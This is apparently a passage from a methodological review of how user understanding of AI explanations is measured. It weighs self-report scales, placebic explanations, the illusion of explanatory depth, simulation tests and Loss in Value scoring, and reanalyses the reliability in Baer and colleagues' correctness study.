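The ratings covered a narrow range, from 3.52 to 4.52 for the phone data and from 2.94 to 4.00 for the smoking data. The features may all have been fairly easy to understand, or people may have overestimated their understanding or wanted to look knowledgeable. The scale can't distinguish these possibilities because it has no questions that a confident but mistaken person would get wrong.

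Rossberg and colleagues then tested whether explanations built from the clearer features were easier to understand. They adapted a questionnaire from Vilone and Longo (2023), who had examined it in *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test* with factor analysis, Cronbach's alpha and a comparison with quantitative metrics. Rossberg and colleagues dropped two items and reworded the rest, and they describe the result as unvalidated. On its scale of 10 to 50 points, 59 people rated the explanations with the clearer features 1.03 points higher for the phone data and 0.08 points higher for the smoking data. Neither difference was significant. Another 60 people saw both versions side by side and chose the one they understood better. They picked the version with the clearer features in 185 of 300 choices for the phone data and 200 of 300 for the smoking data.

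Much of the variation in the ratings came from some people consistently giving higher scores than others. These differences made up 55% of the variance that remained after accounting for the type of explanation in one dataset, and 80% in the other. The researchers could allow for them because everyone rated both types. In a study where different groups rate different explanations, they could easily hide a real effect. The side-by-side choice avoids this problem, but it shows only which explanation people prefer. They can choose "age" over "serum creatinine" without showing that they have understood either explanation.

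### Three other scales

Other scales ask about the explanation, or about the whole experience of using a system. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) contains the Explanation Satisfaction Scale of Robert Hoffman and colleagues, who define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they sufficiently understand the system. Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, modelled their System Causability Scale on an older questionnaire about software usability. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, wanted a scale for longer interactions, such as a conversation in which Evan asks a chatbot several questions about his refusal. They also reviewed how Hoffman's and Holzinger's teams had validated their scales.

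| Scale | What people rate | Main checks | What is missing or weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Understandability | 8 or 9 items on whether a model's input is clear and relevant | Expert review, internal consistency, factor structure confirmed in a second sample | No repeat test, no test of actual comprehension |
| Explanation Satisfaction | 7 or 8 items, depending on the version, on whether an explanation is satisfying, complete, detailed and useful | Expert judgement of content, pilot studies of validity | Wijekoon and colleagues mention no repeat test |
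| System Causability | 10 items, including whether an explanation is understandable and timely | One small pilot study in medicine | Little evidence beyond that pilot |
| XEQ | 18 items on learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement | Expert judgement, internal consistency, factor analysis, repeat test | No comparison with other scales |

Wijekoon and colleagues ran these checks on the XEQ scale. Thirteen experts judged the relevance of 32 candidate items, and the researchers kept the 18 that at least ten experts found relevant, though all 13 agreed on only four. Then 238 people used the scale to rate either a good or a deliberately poor version of one of two systems, a chatbot that recommends courses and a program that handles welfare applications. The good versions scored about 71 out of 90 on average and the poor ones 58. When 35 people repeated the questionnaire four weeks later, their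 two scores correlated at 0.76.

Wijekoon and colleagues call the gap between the good and poor versions evidence of discriminant validity. Discriminant validity in Jacobs and Wallach's sense would require the scale to measure something distinct from trust and general satisfaction. This seems doubtful for XEQ because it has items on both and the exploratory analysis found one dominant factor. The alpha of 0.96 would also be consistent with a halo effect like the one Naveed and colleagues suspected in their scales.

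### Explanations that contain no information

If ratings measured understanding, they should fall when the explanation contains nothing to understand. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues reported that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience, and called the content of such excuses "placebic" information. A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but gives no new information. For example, the bank could write to Evan, "We refused your loan because your application did not qualify for approval."

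In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared such explanations with informative ones. They call the informative ones actionable, meaning only that they add information about the underlying model that may increase understanding. Their 189 participants had to decide when hypothetical people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the largest total payout. Answers could be up to eight years too early or too late. Participants knew each hypothetical person's age, lifespan, marital status and basic pension, and the correct answers came from a public calculator.

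Participants first practised on ten scenarios. After each one, they saw the best filing ages and the size of their error. One group of 63 saw only this feedback. Two other groups of 63 also saw a message that the researchers had written but presented as coming from an "AI agent". For a single person with a long life ahead, the placebic message said that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. The informative message said that people with long lives should file later to get higher monthly payments. Everyone then took a test of ten new scenarios without messages and earned a bonus for accuracy.

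| Group | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic explanations | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Informative explanations | 2.95 | 2.52 |

In the test, the group with informative explanations made significantly smaller errors than the placebic group (p = 0.0025). Its advantage over the group without explanations was significant for the bonus (p = 0.04) but not for errors (p = 0.07). Most of the gaps between the groups had already appeared during practice. The messages could have caused these gaps, since they started after the first scenario, but without a test beforehand it is hard to rule out that one group was slightly better from the start.

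After the test, participants rated nine statements on a seven-point scale, and Shymanski and colleagues averaged the ratings into three measures. None of the three differed significantly between the placebic and informative groups. That alone doesn't show that the groups were equally satisfied, because a study with too few participants can miss a real difference. The researchers therefore ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out differences larger than a chosen margin. They treated differences within half a point as too small to matter.

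Only one of the three measures passed, satisfaction with the agent, and it passed narrowly (p = 0.048). Even a modest correction for multiple tests would have made it fail. Two of its three statements are about enjoying the agent or the collaboration, and only one is about satisfaction with the explanations. The measure closest to perceived understanding was "explanatory power", which included the statement "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better." It showed neither a significant difference (p = 0.09) nor equivalence (p = 0.42). The reported statistics imply that the informative group rated its explanations about 0.44 points higher, so people may well have noticed that informative explanations helped more, and a larger study might have detected this.

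The researchers also tested performance for equivalence and concluded that placebic explanations were no better than none. They treated any difference in average error of less than half a year as negligible. That margin is generous, because informative explanations reduced the average error by only 0.35 years compared with no explanations, which would also count as negligible.

The experiment is good evidence that people can like an agent that has taught them nothing, but much weaker evidence that they can't tell whether they have learned something. It also gives little support to Shymanski and colleagues' earlier argument that most explanations raise satisfaction, because the group given placebic explanations was not detectably more satisfied with its practice than the group given none.

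People with smaller errors did rate the explanatory power of the messages more highly (r = −0.32 between error and rating). Shymanski and colleagues think this is because people who do well feel better about the explanations, however good the explanations are. This is plausible, because participants saw their errors and bonuses before they answered the questionnaire. If the bank tests Evan's understanding and also wants his rating, it should ask for the rating before telling him his score.

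### The illusion of explanatory depth

Evan could also sincerely believe he understands the model and be wrong. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people lowered their ratings of their own understanding of devices and natural phenomena after they had to explain them or apply what they knew. They named this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimate their knowledge of how things work more than their knowledge of facts, such as the names of capitals, or procedures, such as baking. One likely reason is that people who can name the parts of something assume they also know how the parts work together. A feature attribution lists the parts of a decision, but Evan may not learn from it that the effect of his income depends on his credit rating.

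Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion by having participants play private lenders. The participants could see a model's estimate of the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. The explanation was a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests, with colours that showed how much each input had raised or lowered the estimated risk. A moderator supervised 40 participants, and another 107 took part online without one. They rated their own understanding of the model several times on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant they thought they understood the relative importance of the inputs and 7 meant they thought they also understood the effects of individual values and possible interactions between them.

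| When participants rated their understanding | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The prediction test had eight questions. The supervised group got 2.85 right on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing, so both groups had learned something, but not much. Among the supervised participants, 63% gave a lower rating at the end than after exploring the explanations, as did 72% of the online participants.

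Writing an explanation significantly lowered the supervised group's ratings, as in the original experiments, but had no significant effect on the online group, which spent less time on it. Taking the test didn't lower ratings in either group, so people could answer most of the questions wrongly without noticing. The online group lowered its ratings only after seeing the results. That fall shows that participants had expected to do better, but it might also include some discouragement, and the study had no comparison group that received encouraging results.

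It is also unclear how much of the illusion came from the explanations. The online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 on average after five minutes of seeing just the model's predictions, and the explanations added only 0.42 points. By the end their average had fallen to 3.64, below the initial 4.33, even though they almost certainly understood the model better after studying the explanations and seeing the correct answers to eight test questions. A rating seems to depend partly on what a person thinks there is to understand, which can change during a study.

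### The case for asking anyway

Asking is still useful because Evan will act on what he thinks he understands. If he finds the letter baffling, he may never apply again, even if he could have named the $42,000 threshold when asked. If he is sure he understands it, he may not ask the bank a question that would have saved him from taking a pointless second job. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach argue in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* that people's subjective experience of a technology's transparency shapes their trust, their satisfaction and whether they use it. A designer interested in those effects should measure that experience, and a questionnaire is the obvious way.

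Ratings may also carry some information about performance. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022), 286 people answered multiple-choice questions about short texts with help from a virtual agent. Those who rated the agent as more explainable tended to trust it more and to answer more questions correctly. But these participants, too, had seen a running score before rating the agent, so some may have judged it by how well they were doing.

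The best argument for self-report is that it becomes more useful when combined with a test. Suppose the bank asks Evan to predict its decision on ten other applicants and to give the percentage chance that he is right each time. He gets five right, with an average confidence of 80%, so he is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Another applicant also gets five right, but her average confidence is 50%. The test alone wouldn't distinguish between them, although she knows that she is guessing and is more likely to ask for advice. Confidence ratings alone would be worse, because Evan would seem to be the one who understands the model.

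*Measures for explainable AI* similarly advises researchers who use prediction tests to collect a confidence rating with each prediction, along with the person's reasons for it. It warns that people may feel satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is flawed. Chromik and colleagues collected confidence ratings on a five-point scale. The online participants were more confident than the supervised ones, even though their predictions were further from the model's. This comparison between groups is informative, but the ratings can't show how overconfident any one person was, because a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to an exact share of correct answers. Confidence ratings given as percentages can show this if the person makes enough predictions. Most participants in both groups agreed that the procedure had helped them to assess their own understanding (85% of the supervised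 group and 69% of the online group).

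## Can understanding be measured by asking people to predict the model?

Chromik and colleagues' prediction test showed that people had overrated their understanding. It did not show how much they had learned from the explanations, because the online participants had first seen the model's predictions without explanations. To measure what an explanation adds, a researcher has to compare people's predictions with and without it.

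### How the test works

In forward simulation, the simpler test, people predict the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and then predict what the model would do with an altered version of the input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people for these predictions rather than for the alterations Doshi-Velez and Kim had wanted, because predictions are easier to collect in large numbers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still defines the test the same way.

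Suppose the bank wants to know whether feature attributions help people understand its loan model. A forward test could run as follows:

1. Participants study 16 past applications with the model's decisions, but without explanations.
2. They predict the model's decisions on 16 new applications. The researcher withholds the answers, so that nobody can learn from them.
3. Half of the participants go back to the first 16 applications, which now come with feature attributions. The other half, the control group, study the same applications again without attributions.
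4. Everyone predicts the decisions on the 16 new applications a second time.

Say that both groups average 10 correct predictions in the first round. In the second round, the group with attributions averages 13 and the control group 11. The effect of the explanations is then

accuracy with explanations − accuracy without = 13/16 − 11/16 = 12.5 percentage points.

Without a control group, the researcher would have compared 13 with 10 and reported a gain of almost 19 points. A third of that gain came from seeing the examples and the questions twice.

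For a counterfactual test, she could show participants Evan's application and the refusal, then ask them to predict whether the model would still refuse him if his credit rating were B instead of E. Only one group would see the attribution. It shows that the credit rating counted against Evan but not whether a better one would have been enough to change the decision, so even this group would partly have to guess.

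*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same subtraction, but a trained model makes the predictions instead of a person. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models. However, language models can make predictions without using the explanation, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026).

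### Predicting the model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) had earlier tested prediction in a different way, in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. A control group had no model, and the others had a model that used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. In each of these model groups, some people saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for every bathroom, while the rest saw only its predictions.

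After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for twelve more. Because a price is a number, the researchers could measure how far each guess missed:

simulation error = |m − u|,

where m is the model's prediction and u is the participant's guess. If the model predicts $1.2 million, a guess of $1.1 million has an error of $100,000 and a guess of $600,000 has an error six times as large.

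The people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model made the smallest errors in predicting its output (p < 0.001). Those who saw all eight coefficients made the largest errors, larger than the errors of people who saw none. The researchers hadn't planned this second comparison, but they got the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 people and lower prices.

The successful group may not have understood the model. Its members could see the coefficients during the test, so they could calculate the answer, and Sokol and Flach would object that people can replicate a process without understanding it. A pilot study for a later experiment suggests that people did learn something from seeing the coefficients. Participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two coefficients on earlier apartments gave estimates closer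 to the model's predictions, apparently because they remembered how the model worked.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether people could catch the model's mistakes. The model overpriced the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Participants saw the model's prediction and then estimated the price themselves. On average, people who could see the coefficients corrected the mistake less than people who couldn't. In Speith and colleagues' terms, seeing the two coefficients made people better at predicting the model but no better, and possibly worse, at assessing its outputs.

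The test itself may have contributed to this, because someone who has just worked out the model's price may stay close to it when giving her own. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, the researchers therefore stopped asking people to guess the model's price. People who saw the coefficients still corrected the model less, but the researchers detected no difference when a message drew attention to the unusual combination of rooms. They also detected none in the third experiment, where people had written down their own estimates before they saw any model. The harm therefore seems avoidable. But the coefficients didn't make people better at catching the model's mistakes in any of the four experiments, so if the bank wants loan officers who notice unreasonable refusals, it can't rely on a prediction test to find them.

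### How long a correct answer takes

Researchers can also time the answers. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) timed people answering questions about a system that recommended food and medicine to aliens. Participants could see the system's rules as they answered. One rule, for example, recommended certain kinds of food for an alien that was calm, or that was nodding on a sunny day. For some questions, participants had to work out the system's recommendation, which is forward simulation. For others, they checked a given recommendation, or said whether its correctness would change if one fact about the alien were different.

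The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and how many times relevant terms appeared. They recruited 900 people and excluded all but 367, mostly for failing practice questions. The table shows how much each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Medicine (seconds) | Food (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
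| One more term in each recommendation | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Concepts written into the rules, not defined separately | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of the relevant terms | 1.9 | 0.9 |

After a correction for the number of tests, both effects of new concepts were significant in both versions, and repetition had no significant effect in either. Going by the p-values, length had a significant effect only in the medical version, although the paper's text names the food version. Lage and colleagues had expected separate definitions to save time because they shorten the rules. They suggest the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

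Accuracy stayed flat, but it was sensitive enough to register some differences, since it fell on the questions about a changed fact. There must also be a limit to how far people can make up for complicated rules by taking longer. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, had 1,000 people work out the outputs of several models and found that accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

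The time a reader takes to answer correctly is probably a better indicator of understandability than of understanding. If two explanations both lead a reader to the right prediction, the one that takes less time is easier to grasp. The difference may not matter to Evan, who reads one letter, but a loan officer who reads 100 explanations a day would lose over half an hour if each took 20 seconds longer.

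Lage and colleagues made times comparable by counting only correct answers and subtracting each person's average. This allows for people who are slow in general, but not for those who slow down more than others when there is more to read. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) did not score speed in their prediction test, partly because it might penalise people who like to take in all the information before they answer. They also wanted participants to think carefully. Applicants may start to skim if a bank tells them they are being timed.

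### What can spoil the test

Participants may predict the right answer instead of the model's answer. One of the models in Hase and Bansal's study judged from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was right about 83% of the time. A person who knew everyone's income and nothing about the model would therefore predict its answers correctly about 83% of the time. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose test cases with equal numbers of correct and incorrect model answers of each kind (above $50,000 or not). The same person would then score 50%, the same as random guessing.

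The bank could do the same with old loans whose outcomes it knows. It would choose them so that half of the borrowers the model would refuse had repaid, and half of those it would approve had defaulted. But the model would then be wrong on half of the test cases, so the scores would no longer show how well people predict it on ordinary applicants.

An explanation can also reveal the output. If the bank shows people a letter that begins "We refused your loan" and asks what the model decided, they can answer without understanding the model. The explanation method LIME similarly produces the model's predicted probability along with a feature attribution. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that had people predict outputs for the same cases that the explanations covered. For forward tests, they avoided this problem by explaining some cases and testing people on others.

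In counterfactual tests, it is harder to decide whether an explanation gives the answer away. Evan's letter mentions an income of $42,000. If the altered application has an income of $45,000, the letter practically contains the answer, but the bank also wanted him to learn this from it. The researcher should therefore alter other inputs too. Otherwise, she will find out only that people remember one number.

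Guessing distorts the scores in another way. Suppose people know the answers to a share k of the questions and guess blindly between two options on the rest. Their expected accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1.

In the bank's test, the group with attributions answered 81.25% of the questions correctly, and the control group answered 68.75% correctly. After correcting for guessing, we can estimate that they knew 62.5% and 37.5% of the answers. The explanations therefore raised the share of known answers by 25 points, twice the difference in accuracy. This correction is rough because real people also have hunches and false beliefs, but it shows why researchers shouldn't compare a gain on a two-option test directly with one on a ten-option test. The chance level can also be higher than the number of options suggests. If the model refuses 80% of the applicants in the test, anyone who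 always answers "refuse" will be right 80% of the time.

Letting people skip questions creates a different bias. A reader of the $42,000 letter could answer only the questions about income and get them all right. Hase and Bansal made participants predict every case, so that an explanation that covers very few cases would not look better than one that helps a little with all of them.

Some researchers report only people's accuracy with explanations. For example, *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers* reports that people correctly predicted between 85% and 96% of decisions from four methods' explanations, but 49% from those of a fifth, ProtoPool. The gap is good evidence that something was wrong with ProtoPool's explanations. But the percentages don't show how much the other four methods helped, because people might have predicted many of those decisions without any explanation.

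### Do explanations improve predictions?

With these precautions, Hase and Bansal compared five methods with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. The study used the personal records and also film reviews, which a second model had classified as positive or negative. Before participants saw explanations, their average accuracy was 63% on the reviews and 71% on the records. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with explanations, grouping the same predictions first by type of data and then by type of test.

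| Method | Reviews | Records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, a feature attribution | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor, a rule under which the output rarely changes | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype, a similar case | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary, steps towards a different output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

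Only the two results in bold were significant, with p-values of 0.014 and 0.032, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for the ten comparisons in its half of the table. But the margins of error were about 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The study is evidence that none of these methods reliably produced a large improvement, but not that they were useless.

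Hase and Bansal also had no separate control group. They compared each person's predictions before and after the explanations, and attributed any improvement to the explanations alone. But in the forward test, people had also studied the examples a second time. This probably didn't help much, since most of the forward results are close to zero. If it did, the explanations contributed even less than the table suggests.

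The prototypes seem to have helped in the counterfactual test but not in the forward test. Hase and Bansal suggest that people may need to see such an explanation beside the case they are judging. In the forward test, they had to remember what they had learned from 16 explained examples, which some said was difficult. The test therefore measured memory as well as understanding. Testing both is appropriate for a loan officer who has to anticipate the model without help, but less so for Evan, who can reread his letter.

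In one of the film reviews, the model classed a sentence about "a bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor's rule contained only the word "bittersweet". The altered sentence had "teary" instead, along with other changes, and the model classed it as negative. Anchor's rule covered only sentences containing "bittersweet", so it gave people no basis for predicting how the model would class the altered one.

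Participants also rated how well each explanation showed "why the system thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people made better predictions when they had rated an explanation more highly. For the reviews, they estimated that accuracy changed by between −2.9 and +5.2 points when the rating was 5 instead of 4. In 2026, researchers directly tested a separate question, whether people predict worse when an explanation misstates the model's reasons.

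### Giving credit for near misses

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could measure how far off each guess was because the model's output was a price. When the output is a choice, such as a move in a game, researchers usually mark a prediction as right or wrong. Koujalgi and colleagues found that this scoring can make most of the data uninformative. They asked 86 people to predict an agent's moves in a version of tic-tac-toe with 36 squares. Ten people predicted the first move correctly, three the second, three the third, and about nine in ten the fourth. When nearly everyone is wrong or nearly everyone is right, scores can hardly differ between explanations.

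Their solution uses the model's own estimates of how good each option is. If V is this estimate, the Loss in Value of a prediction is

V(option the model chose) − V(option the participant predicted).

Suppose the bank replaces its yes-or-no model with one that can also offer a smaller loan. The new model estimates the bank's profit from Evan under each option.

| Option | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
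| Refuse | $0 |
| Lend $4,000 | −$10 |
| Lend $8,000 | −$250 |
| Lend $12,500 | −$900 |

The model refuses Evan because every loan would lose money. A person who predicted a loan of $4,000 has a loss of 0 − (−10), or $10, and one who predicted the full $12,500 has a loss of $900. Suppose there are two groups of ten people, and two people in each group predict the refusal. Right-or-wrong scoring gives both groups the same accuracy, 20%, even if their average losses differ. If the other eight predict a loan of $4,000 in the group with explanations and the full loan in the control group, the average loss is $8 in the first group and $720 in the second.

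The average is sensitive to extreme errors, though. If one person in the first group had predicted the full loan instead of $4,000, the group's average loss would have risen from $8 to $97. Koujalgi and colleagues also propose a Loss in Rank, which counts how many places the predicted option ranks below the one the agent chose. It limits the influence of extreme errors but ignores how close two options are in value. In their game, predicting the agent's second-best move always gave a Loss in Rank of 1. The Loss in Value for that prediction was 0.0109 on one move and 0.0427 on another, where the agent's preference for its best move was about four times as strong.

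The new scores made little difference in the researchers' own data. With right-or-wrong scoring, they had found no significant differences between the groups given different explanations. With the new scores they found one, in rank on the first move (p = 0.04). They found no significant differences when they rescored an earlier study, which had 124 participants and only four options. Participants often all made the same prediction, and a finer score can't help much when they do.

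A later study gives the method more support. In *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024) had 69 people predict an agent's moves in a similar game. The original explanations, used by 34 people, were charts of the agent's score for every square. The other 35 used a version that designers had revised to suit a wider range of problem-solving styles. The changes included a list of the agent's five best moves with their exact scores.

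Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, compared the two ways of scoring on 17 predictions. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a noticeable difference between the versions on only one prediction, while Loss in Value scoring showed a difference on six. The researchers identified these differences by looking at a chart, which is a weaker standard than a significance test, but the differences led to a useful discovery about the list of five best moves, which came from the agent's previous turn. On three of the six predictions, the game had continued in the same direction, so a move from the list was usually still a good guess. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game, and people with the revised version chose outdated moves from the list significantly more often than people who had never seen the list.

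Loss in Value also showed that women made significantly smaller errors than men with both versions, a difference that right-or-wrong scoring had missed. Overall, the revised explanations appear to have made predictions worse, even though the people who used them wrote better descriptions of the agent's behaviour, averaging 129 points against 109 in the other group. The difference in description scores was only just significant (p = 0.049) in a one-sided test for improvement.

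The bank could also use Loss in Value with its current yes-or-no model if the model gives a probability for each answer. If the model gives refusal 52% and approval 48%, a person who predicts approval has a loss of 4 points. At 95% and 5%, the loss is 90 points. If the model returns only its decision, researchers can only score predictions as right or wrong.

Partial credit also brings back the problem of people who predict the right answer instead of the model's. A good player who knows nothing about the agent will usually pick a strong move. If the agent plays well, it will have given that move a high score, so her loss will be small. A control group corrects for this if its members play equally well, but not if the explanations teach people the game without teaching them anything about the agent, as a list of the five best moves might. Researchers could check for this by adding positions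 in which the agent gives a high score to a bad move, much as Hase and Bansal filled half of their test with the model's mistakes.

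## Do the different measures of understanding agree?

In Hamid and colleagues' study, people with the revised explanations described the agent better than the other group but predicted its moves worse. The reason is unclear because the two sets of explanations differed in many ways. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the correctness of an explanation and took three measures from the same 200 people. Participants predicted the decisions of a simulated AI, described the pattern they thought it used, and rated how well they understood it.

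### A task without prior knowledge

Someone who can predict a loan model's decisions may simply know a lot about lending. To keep prior knowledge from helping, Baer and colleagues used meaningless curves. Each curve wandered randomly over 200 points. They added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), 30 points wide, at a random place. The wandering produced bumps of similar size, so the added one was hard to find by eye. A heatmap over the curve, in the style of a feature attribution, highlighted the part that had supposedly decided the AI's classification. The highlight's position didn't reveal the class, because peaks and valleys were equally likely to appear anywhere. Participants had to work out what mattered about the highlighted part.

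The study used no actual AI. Because the researchers had made the curves, they knew the reason for every classification and could set the correctness of the heatmap exactly. For one group, the heatmap covered the whole peak or valley. For the other three, they moved it sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area still covered the peak or valley, and the rest fell on a neighbouring part that did not affect the decision. At 85%, the shift was only four or five points. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike in every group.

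Participants first predicted the class of 20 curves and learned the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted 20 more without feedback. The heatmaps stayed on screen during this test, so the scores reflect both what people had learned about the AI and how well they could use an explanation.

After the test, participants described the AI's pattern in their own words. Two coders marked a description as correct if it named local peaks or valleys, and they agreed fairly well before discussing their differences (κ = 0.745). Participants also rated five statements adapted from Hoffman's Explanation Satisfaction Scale, including one about whether they understood how the AI works.

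### How much correctness mattered

Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5 on this test.

| Correctness | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | People who stated the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Baer and colleagues first used an ordinary test to check whether the group with less correct heatmaps did worse. They then used a non-inferiority test, a one-directional version of the equivalence tests in Shymanski and colleagues' study. This checked whether the data ruled out a drop of 0.10 or more, which equals two extra errors in 20 questions.

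Accuracy was 0.066 lower at 85% correctness than at 100%, but neither test was significant (p = 0.059 and p = 0.206). The true drop could be as large as 0.148, or there could be none. It is therefore unclear whether a small loss of correctness harms understanding, which matters because real explanation methods could plausibly differ by this much. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, by 0.146 and 0.165. It also fell significantly between 85% and 70%, by 0.081. Between 70% and 55% it fell by only 0.019, and the non-inferiority test ruled out a drop of 0.10.

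Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further losses make little difference. A simpler explanation is that scores were already close to chance at 70%, where the average was 0.544. The non-inferiority test was almost certain to rule out a further drop of 0.10, because that would have required people to do worse than chance. Between 100% and 70%, where scores had room to fall, the two drops were about the same size (0.066 and 0.081), as they would be in a steady decline.

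Participants were also split, which the averages don't show. Even with fully correct heatmaps, fewer than half of the participants (23 of 51) scored at least 0.8, and many of the others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 0.75. Lower correctness seems to have reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the less correct heatmaps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place.

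### Right predictions from the wrong rule

People who predicted well could not always name the pattern, which suggests that prediction and description measure different things. Of the 23 people who scored at least 0.8 with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Luck probably doesn't explain their scores, since someone who guesses has only a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 of 20 questions right.

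These 11 people may have learned to associate certain shapes under the heatmap with a class without forming a rule. Or they may have found a different rule that usually gave the same answer, or known the right one but struggled to describe it. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that a single open question can't distinguish these cases, and suggest interviews or asking people to think aloud as they predict.

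Only 2 of the 14 people in this group who stated the right rule scored below 0.8. At 85% correctness, 9 of 17 did. Some of those nine may have known what to look for but looked in slightly the wrong place because the heatmap had moved. The coders also accepted brief answers, so a person who only mentioned "peaks" could count as knowing the rule.

Across the four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap, for example by writing that the AI "focused on the hot areas". They may not have realised that the colours merely marked a part of the curve to examine. If so, they failed to understand the explanation itself, and a low prediction score alone wouldn't have revealed this.

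The difference between predicting the model's decisions and knowing its rule could matter a lot to Evan. If the bank's model refuses people solely because of their credit rating but Evan believes it uses income, he might still predict most of its decisions correctly, because low incomes and poor ratings often occur together. He could then spend a year raising his income and be refused again. Asking him why the model refuses people would have exposed his mistake.

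### Do ratings fail only when explanations are incorrect?

Averaged over the four groups, the five ratings correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with prediction accuracy (at most 0.24). In the group that saw fully correct heatmaps, the ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43, while in the other groups most of the correlations were near zero. Baer and colleagues conclude that self-reports corresponded to accuracy only when explanations were fully correct, and suggest that this might help explain why earlier studies found that ratings and tests disagreed. If they are right, a bank could use its applicants' ratings to gauge their understanding only if it already knew that its explanations were correct.

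However, a correlation also depends on how reliably the test distinguishes between people. Where nearly everyone is guessing, one person gets 12 answers right and another gets 8 by luck, and no rating could predict which of them will do better. The published means and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of this problem. The calculation below is not in Baer and colleagues' paper. It uses Kuder–Richardson formula 21, a relative of Cronbach's alpha for questions with right and wrong answers:

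KR-21 = k/(k − 1) × [1 − p(1 − p)/(k × s²)].

Here k is the number of questions, p is the mean accuracy and s is the standard deviation of people's accuracy. The term p(1 − p)/k is the variance that luck alone would produce if everyone were equally able. The formula compares it with the variance that the researchers found. For the group at 70% correctness,

KR-21 = 20/19 × [1 − (0.544 × 0.456)/(20 × 0.131²)] ≈ 0.29.

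So only about 29% of the variation in that group's scores reflects real differences between people. Unreliable scores weaken a correlation, multiplying it by the square root of their reliability. The third column of the table shows the correlations to expect if ratings had the same relationship to people's real ability in every group and only the test's reliability differed.

| Correctness | Estimated reliability | Expected correlations | Observed correlations |
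|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.85 | (starting point) | 0.28 to 0.43 |
| 85% | 0.67 | 0.25 to 0.38 | Mostly near zero, 0.25 for helpfulness |
| 70% | 0.29 | 0.16 to 0.25 | Mostly near zero |
| 55% | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.21 | Mostly near zero, 0.22 for helpfulness |

At 70% and 55%, the expected correlations are small, and a correlation from about 50 people has a margin of error of almost 0.3. Values near zero are therefore unsurprising and are not evidence that people's ratings lose their meaning when explanations are incorrect.

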